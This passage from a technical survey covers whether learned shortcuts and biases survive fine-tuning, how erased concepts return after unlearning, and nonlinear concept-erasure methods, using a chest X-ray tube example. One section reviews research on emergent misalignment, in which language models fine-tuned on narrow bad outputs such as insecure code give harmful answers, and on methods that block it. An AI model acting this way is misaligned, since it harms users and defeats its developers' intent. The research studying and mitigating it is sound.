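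Researchers tested whether a shortcut survives further training using ResNet-18 networks. They trained the networks on ImageNet with a yellow square added to some of the dog pictures, then adapted them to other tasks whose pictures had no square. They measured how often adding the square made an adapted network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. Across a range of new tasks, networks that had seen the square remained more sensitive to it than networks trained on clean ImageNet. The effect was weaker when all layers were trained during adaptation than when only the last one was. To the researchers' surprise, how many of the original pictures had the square did not predict how much sensitivity remained. Earlier research on planted triggers had already found that sensitivity to a pattern can outlast fine-tuning on data that lack it.

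Then they placed the square at random in the new pictures, so that it was not correlated with any label. Retraining the last layer on these pictures did not fully remove the sensitivity, but training all layers did. This is consistent with the linear argument, since the new pictures contain the artifact and training on them can correct its weight.

Natural features persisted too. In one experiment, dogs always appeared with people in the original pictures and cats never did. After further training on pictures without people, the networks still responded strongly to people, whichever layers were retrained. In another, the original faces were mostly old men and young women. A new output layer trained on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age, still tended to call men old.

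The last experiment used unmodified ImageNet. A yellow circle pushes ordinary ImageNet networks toward "tennis ball", and a chain pattern pushes them toward "chainlink fence". Networks adapted from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, which has neither class, still reacted to both shapes, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone did not. The CIFAR-10-only networks are the closest these experiments come to a comparison network that never learned the artifact, but they were trained from scratch on small pictures and differ from ImageNet networks in many other ways.

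Later results are mixed. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) trained image classifiers on several tasks in sequence and found that bias from one task affected both earlier and later tasks and accumulated over longer sequences. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared versions of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and found no consistent relation between performance gaps before and after adaptation, either between men and women or between people with lighter and darker skin. A survey, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), notes that apart from the work of Salman and colleagues, research on bias transfer has mostly dealt with language.

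### Projecting during the further training

If further training might move the artifact, one could keep the projection active during training so that the network adapts to it. A-ClArC, a relative of P-ClArC, works somewhat like this. It moves every picture to the average position of the pictures with the artifact, then trains the later layers. Before that training, the classifier would assign most pictures to the artifact's class. Because the artifact signal is now the same for all pictures, the later layers can't learn to tell pictures apart by it.

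Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which applies the idea to language models by setting chosen directions in the activations to a constant during fine-tuning. They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

The ablation changes the activations that later layers receive and stops gradients from flowing back through the ablated directions. Casademunt described tests that separated these two effects on a Qwen and a Mistral model. In one of the models, changing the activations while letting the gradients through worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the effect. She calls it an open question why the models differ, and suggests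 that one of them may have had other misaligned directions that were easy to learn. She also thinks ablation could suit spurious correlations, where the aim is to keep the model from using an axis in either direction, but it might require a very thorough search for all the directions involved.

Two later studies of emergent misalignment are relevant to that worry. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, projected a small set of directions out of a 14-billion-parameter model's activations on every pass during fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to none, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The model also lost the narrow behavior it was being trained on, which would be a serious loss if that behavior had been the purpose of the training. Applying the same projection to the weight updates instead had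 no effect (26.6 against 26.7 percent). Three edits to the weights after training also failed. After the most precise edit, about 97 percent of the pattern that carried the misalignment formed again inside the space the edit had cleared.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a penalty instead of a projection. They penalized selected sparse-autoencoder features only for moving further in the misaligned direction, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. At a strong setting, this cut misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of training data and lowered performance on the intended task by about 4 percent. But misalignment came back when fine-tuning continued for much longer. Their evidence is consistent with other features or layers taking over the role of the blocked ones, much as x₁ took over from x₂ in the linear example.

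### Reversal after unlearning

The clearest look at what happens inside a network during relearning comes from Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. They trained two-layer networks to recognize logical formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". In these networks, one can read from the first layer's weights which units detect which clause. They then deleted one clause by three methods:

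- Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong.
- The task vector method trains a copy to be better at the clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original.
- Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original, using only data that don't involve the clause.

Each method brought recognition of the clause to zero. The team trained the networks again and counted the epochs until the networks recognized the clause in 80 percent of the cases where it held. The table gives the median, with a limit of 60 epochs.

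| Method of deletion | Trained on the deleted clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs never) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

The distilled student is a rough comparison network because it learned new weights from data without the clause. It needed 17 epochs, while the others needed 7 and 10, so the others had a head start. The first two methods had barely changed the weights, with a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between old and new weights of at most 0.017, compared with about 1 for distillation.

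The right-hand column is more worrying for a repaired classifier because the deleted clause came back without appearing in the training data. Kodama and colleagues tested whether the weights had drifted randomly or returned along the same path. For each unit, they calculated what fraction of the length of the weight change during relearning lay along the line of the original deletion. For a clause with four variables, a random change would average about 0.42, but the measured averages were between 0.91 and 1.00. The measure doesn't distinguish forward from backward, but the weights probably moved backward, since the clause became recognizable again. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the clauses share features, so training on one restores weights that another needs. If a classifier detects tubes and ribs with the same edge detectors, further training on tube-free X-rays might restore deleted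 tube detection in a similar way, though nobody has shown this for artifacts.

*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tested two ways of erasing a concept from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a linear projection to edit the weights that connect the prompt to the picture. Liu and Zhang erased ten kinds of object one at a time, briefly trained the model further in one of two ways, and used a separate classifier to measure how often the object appeared when requested. The figures are average percentages.

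| Method | Original model | After erasure | After guided training | After training on example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 |
| UCE | 74.88 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

A model shown pictures of an object may be learning it from scratch, and the experiments included no comparison model that had never known the object. In the painting-style tests, the ESD model's similarity score for Caravaggio was 0.971 after training on examples, compared with 0.226 for the original model. A score this far above the original suggests that training taught the model something new, rather than only uncovering what was there. The return of the objects therefore shows that erasure is easy to reverse, but not how much of that ease is due to leftover information.

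### Repairs that held

However, some evidence suggests that further training can weaken inherited bias. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that the bias that remains depends on how strongly the feature correlates with the label in the new data, how noticeable the feature is, and how many new images there are. Shifting the balance of the new data by about 20 percentage points was often enough to offset the bias while keeping most of the benefit of pretraining. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) likewise reports that fine-tuning can partly overwrite earlier biases in language models, and cites work in which an early debiasing step reduced bias in later tasks.

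A bias that a model picks up during further training can be partly undone. Sun and Troitskii subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from those after it and kept only the strongest components of the difference. Keeping 5 to 20 percent of the components shrank the accuracy gap between groups by 23 to 68 percent on four text datasets and lowered overall accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. When the marker was the only thing to learn, the method worked only by returning the model to its original weights.

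The closest case to pruning an artifact and then training on biased data is Marks and colleagues' classifier of professors and nurses, which did not go back to relying on gender. The test was easy because profession explained the labels as well as gender did, so using gender again would have corrected few errors. In the linear example, the pull on b₂ would also vanish if d had no noise. A harder test would add label errors or make the evidence for profession less clear, so that gender predicted the labels better than the remaining features did.

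## Can the remaining information be erased as well?

LEACE gives the activations the same mean with and without an artifact, but a nonlinear probe can use any other difference between the two groups. If an eraser makes the whole distribution of activations the same in both groups, the activations are independent of the artifact, and no probe given only the activations can predict it better than guessing. Protecting against every probe requires this stronger condition.

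Several methods aim to make the activations fully independent of the erased attribute. Their tests used text, and the attribute was a person's gender or race, or the toxicity of a prompt, never an image artifact. Full independence also has a limit that better algorithms can't remove, which applies when someone knows the diagnosis as well as the activations.

### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

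One way to target nonlinear traces is to add features such as squares and products to the activations, then erase linearly from the longer list. A kernel is a function that computes the dot product of two such lists without constructing them, so the lists can be very long or even infinite. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to RLACE, which trains a projection and a classifier against each other. The aim is to make the longer list linearly guarded.

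Erasing information for one kernel does not always hide it from a probe that uses another. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1, equally often, in pictures with a tube. In pictures without a tube, it is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2, equally often. The mean is 0 and the average square is 1 in both groups, so an eraser that works with the activation and its square has nothing to remove. But the square is always 1 with a tube and 0 or 4 without one, so a probe that checks whether the square is close to 1 is never wrong.

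A richer kernel doesn't solve this by itself because, as Akbari and colleagues note, linear erasure in the feature space would produce independence only if the features were roughly normally distributed.

The newer methods use kernels differently, to measure how far apart the two distributions are after the edit. One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average k within the tube group) + (average k within the other group) − 2 × (average k across the groups)

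A common choice for k is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, with σ = 1, MMD² is 0.57 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.15, so the Gaussian kernel detects the difference that the squares did not.

### Density matching with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number r of dimensions and makes the two groups' distributions as similar as possible. They minimize

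L(U) = γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²

by gradient descent. The r columns of U span the directions to keep, and the projection is UUᵀ. The first term, weighted by γ, keeps the columns perpendicular and of length 1. After training, they replace UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection. A second version, called cascaded, applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, because minimizing MMD did not reliably remove strong linear signals.

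If MMD were zero over the whole population, no probe could recover the attribute. Training only makes MMD small on a sample, so the only exact guarantee comes from the LEACE stage: no linear probe can recover the attribute on the data used for fitting.

They then trained small neural networks to recover the attribute and averaged the accuracy over five runs. This table shows results for the cascaded version on BERT's activations for short biographies. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 53.5 percent of the time for gender and 33.5 percent for profession.

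| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 767 (LEACE alone) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

A projection can therefore hide an attribute from nonlinear probes, but here it had to remove about 600 of the 768 dimensions, and profession accuracy fell by about 14 points. Task accuracy fell less when race was hidden in a collection of tweets, which a network had encoded in 300 dimensions. Keeping only 15 dimensions lowered the probes' accuracy on race from 88.0 to 57.2 percent, where guessing gives 50, and accuracy on sentiment from 75.8 to 70.2 percent.

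Saillenfest and Lemberger also report description lengths, which are harder to interpret. With 150 dimensions left, encoding 100,000 gender labels took about 192,000 bits, compared with 2,700 before erasure. A code that ignored the activations and gave both labels equal probability would need only 100,000 bits. The probes must have given high probability to the wrong label in many cases, so differences between methods above 100,000 bits are weak evidence of how thoroughly each one erased gender.

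### Obliviator

Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between the kernel features of two variables. For an artifact that is either present or absent, HSIC is MMD² times a constant that depends on how common the artifact is.

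Each round has two steps:

1. Train an encoder with one hidden layer. Its output E should have low HSIC with the attribute and high HSIC with both the original activations and the input to this round. If task labels are available, E should also have high HSIC with them.
2. Search the smooth functions of E for those that vary most closely with the original activations, the round's input and any task labels, but have zero covariance with the attribute. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

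The second step makes the useful information easier for the next encoder to keep. With a Gaussian kernel, an HSIC of zero means independence. But as with density matching, the algorithm estimates HSIC from a finite sample and may not reduce it to zero.

Akbari and colleagues tested each result with three neural networks and seven SVMs with Gaussian kernels. Obliviator brought the best probe's accuracy close to chance on the biographies and on two collections of tweets. Random forests and a deeper neural network recovered no more than these probes. The deeper network's accuracy also fell close to chance on its own training data. This is stronger evidence of erasure than a low score on new data, because a flexible probe can usually fit whatever differences exist in its training data.

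One of their checks shows that relying on a single kind of probe can be misleading. They trained one encoder with four hidden layers and left out the second step. Neural network probes then performed at chance, but an SVM recovered the attribute with about 80 percent accuracy. When they used the second step only to reduce the number of dimensions, the neural networks did as well as the SVM. The information had been present before that step, but in a form that made the neural networks hard to train.

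The last traces took the longest to erase. On BERT's representations of biographies, Obliviator needed 22 seconds to lower the best probe's accuracy from 99.4 to 70 percent, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60 percent to chance.

### An encoder and decoder that know the attribute

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The encoder e turns the activations x into a shorter list E = e(x). The decoder d receives E and also the true value of the attribute, Z. They train both to minimize

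average of ‖x − d(E, Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(E, Z)

Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, E can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse. The second term penalizes E for encoding the attribute, and a larger λ makes the erasure stricter.

The guarantee rests on one identity. If E is independent of Z, then

I(x; E) = H(x | Z) − H(x | E, Z)

The last term is the remaining uncertainty about the activations given both E and Z. Perfect reconstruction makes it zero, so E then holds as much information about x as any function of x that is independent of the attribute can. The proof assumes that the activations come from two independent sources, the attribute and everything else. Simai and colleagues point out that training on finite data may not reach the ideal solution it describes.

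They compared the method with Obliviator on the biographies, using neural network probes with five hidden layers. They trained each probe three times and kept the highest accuracy. The table gives approximate profession accuracy at similar levels of gender leakage, where guessing gender gives about 54 percent accuracy. The Obliviator column covers versions trained with and without profession labels, which the new method never uses.

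| Source of activations | Gender accuracy | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Each figure comes from whichever of five training runs had the best trade-off, so typical runs would look somewhat worse. The probes also still predicted gender slightly better than chance, by about 9 points for LLaMA.

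More information remained in a second test, on whether a prompt is toxic. Newly trained probes identified toxic prompts from the language model Qwen2.5-7B's final activations with 86.8 percent accuracy. After the team encoded the activations and decoded them with a changed toxicity value, new probes still reached 77.1 percent, where guessing gives 50. A probe given only the prompt's topic reached 71.4 percent. Some topics attract more toxic prompts than others, so an eraser that preserves the topic can't remove all information about toxicity.

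All these methods estimate a distance between distributions, which takes many examples. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on batches of 16,384 texts. Saillenfest and Lemberger used batches of 8,192 for gender and 2,048 for race, though batches of 512 still gave usable results. In CANDID-PTX, a batch of 2,048 X-rays would contain only about 150 with a tube. How well the estimates would work on that dataset is unknown.

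### Why independent activations can still reveal the artifact

Even perfect erasure has a logical limit. Let W be 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 for a healthy lung, let Z be 1 if a tube is present and 0 otherwise, and let E be the erased activations. Suppose W and Z are associated, E is independent of Z, and E still carries some information about W. Then anyone who knows the diagnosis can learn something about the tube from E.

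The proof assumes the opposite, that the tube makes no difference to E among patients with the same diagnosis. Take any set A of possible activations. Let a₁ and a₀ be the chances that E falls in A for sick and healthy patients, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of patients with and without a tube who are sick. Then

P(E in A | Z = z) = a₀ + π_z(a₁ − a₀)

Since E is independent of Z, this value is the same for z = 1 and z = 0, so (π₁ − π₀)(a₁ − a₀) = 0. The tube and the diagnosis are associated, so π₁ and π₀ differ, and a₁ must equal a₀. This holds for every set A, so E carries no information about the diagnosis, which contradicts our assumption.

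He et al. proved a similar conflict for linear guardedness. The version here covers every kind of probe, so replacing LEACE with a stronger eraser doesn't avoid the conflict.

The proof assumes only two diagnoses. With three, activations can keep some diagnostic information that is independent of the tube. Suppose pneumothorax is more common when a tube is present, while pneumonia and healthy lungs are less common by equal amounts. A number that is 1 for pneumonia, 0 for healthy lungs, and 0 or 1 with equal probability for pneumothorax then separates pneumonia from healthy lungs perfectly, yet is independent of the tube both overall and within each diagnosis.

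The earlier example with two diagnoses shows how the conflict affects patients. Half of the patients have a pneumothorax. Of those, 80 percent have a tube, and of those without a pneumothorax, 20 percent do. Suppose an eraser reduces each X-ray to a number E that is either 0 or 1.

| Patient | Share of pictures | Chance that E = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 40% | 25% |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 10% | 100% |
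| Healthy, tube | 10% | 0% |
| Healthy, no tube | 40% | 0% |

E is 1 for 20 percent of patients with a tube and 20 percent of those without, so E alone gives a probe no information about the tube. Among sick patients, however, E detects the tube with an AUROC of 0.875. As a pneumothorax detector, E finds every untreated case but misses three quarters of the treated ones.

This detector is right for 70 percent of patients, and no classifier based on independent activations could do better. Such a classifier has to call the same share of patients sick in both tube groups. The true shares are 80 and 20 percent, so its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 60 percent. Because the groups are equally large, its overall error rate is at least 30 percent. In CANDID-PTX, 88 percent of the pictures with a tube and 11 percent of those without one show a pneumothorax. There, a classifier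 that made no mistakes on the pictures without a tube would miss about seven in eight of the pneumothoraces in the pictures with a tube.

Akbari and colleagues measured how much more erasure lowers sentiment accuracy as the association gets stronger. They used tweets labeled happy or sad and written in African-American or Standard American English. The benchmark treats dialect as a label for race. The researchers varied how often happy tweets were in African-American English and sad tweets in Standard American English. The table shows the accuracy of a sentiment classifier, in percent, after Obliviator had lowered the accuracy of the best probe for race to a given level.

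| Best probe's accuracy on race | 50% agreement | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Erasing race lowered performance by less than one point when there was no association, but by almost 15 points with 80 percent agreement. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to sampling, since a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the true dependence between activations and race. That may contribute, but the proof shows that some loss would remain even with a perfect estimate if the classifier had to work on data with the same skew.

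Simai and colleagues ran a simulation with known activation contents and varied how strongly the attribute was associated with the other content. Neural network probes for the erased attribute stayed at chance at every strength. Erasure removed only the part of the other content that was associated with the attribute, and it removed more as the association grew stronger. The probes received only the erased activations, so this test didn't cover the limit, which concerns probes that also have access to the associated content.

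### When the label unlocks the artifact

When an artifact and the label are unrelated, information about the artifact can also appear only in combination with the label. In the earlier example, the activation is E = W XOR Z, which is 1 when exactly one of W and Z is 1. If W and Z are independent fair coin flips, E alone holds 0 bits about the tube, but E and W together give the full 1 bit, because Z = E XOR W.

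An eraser that minimizes the HSIC or MMD between E and the tube would leave this E unchanged, because both are already zero.

One response is to apply the penalty within each diagnosis, as TC-LEACE does for means. He and colleagues show that if the activations are independent of the tube within each diagnosis, no score computed from them, with or without the diagnosis, can predict the tube better than the diagnosis alone does. In CANDID-PTX, that caps the AUROC for predicting the tube at about 0.886. This seems the better goal for repairing a shortcut, because a classifier may then recognize the disease without treating patients with the same diagnosis differently according to their tubes. The difficulty is again that few X-rays show a tube but no pneumothorax.

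### What a guarantee on one layer leaves out

Full independence gives a much stronger guarantee for the later layers than linear guardedness does. If everything that reaches the next layer is independent of the tube, then so is anything the network computes from it. Linear guardedness can leave a nonlinear trace of the tube, which a ReLU can turn into a linear one.

The condition requires everything reaching the next layer to be jointly independent of the tube. Erasing each image position separately doesn't ensure this. Suppose one patch contributes W, a fair coin flip independent of the tube, and another contributes W XOR Z. Each patch alone is independent of the tube, but a later layer that combines them can compute Z exactly. Skip connections and unedited tokens can also carry the information past the edit. Simai and colleagues edited Qwen's final activations because, they note, later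 attention to unedited positions partly undoes an edit made in an earlier block.

The output of a nonlinear eraser can also be hard to put back into a network. It has a different format from the original activations, so a frozen classifier can't use it directly. Decoding it with "no tube" as the attribute for every picture would restore the format and keep the result independent of the tube, because the result depends only on E. However, the decoder's errors may be too large. When Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen's activations with decoded ones at every word, the text became unusable. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the attribute did similar damage, so the damage came from the reconstruction. A code with 2,048 numbers instead of 512, trained on more positions in the text, brought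 perplexity down to 10.9.

They obtained more fluent text by keeping the original activations and adding only the difference between two decoded versions, one for each value of the attribute. The result contains the original activations, so the independence guarantee no longer applies. This may not matter for generating less toxic text, but repairing a classifier this way would change how the artifact affects the output without erasing it.

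Independence is also guaranteed only for the population on which the eraser was fitted. At a second hospital, where half of the patients have a pneumothorax whether or not they have a tube, E from the table would be 1 for 12.5 percent of patients with a tube and 50 percent of those without. E alone would then predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.69, and the classifier would still miss three quarters of the treated patients.
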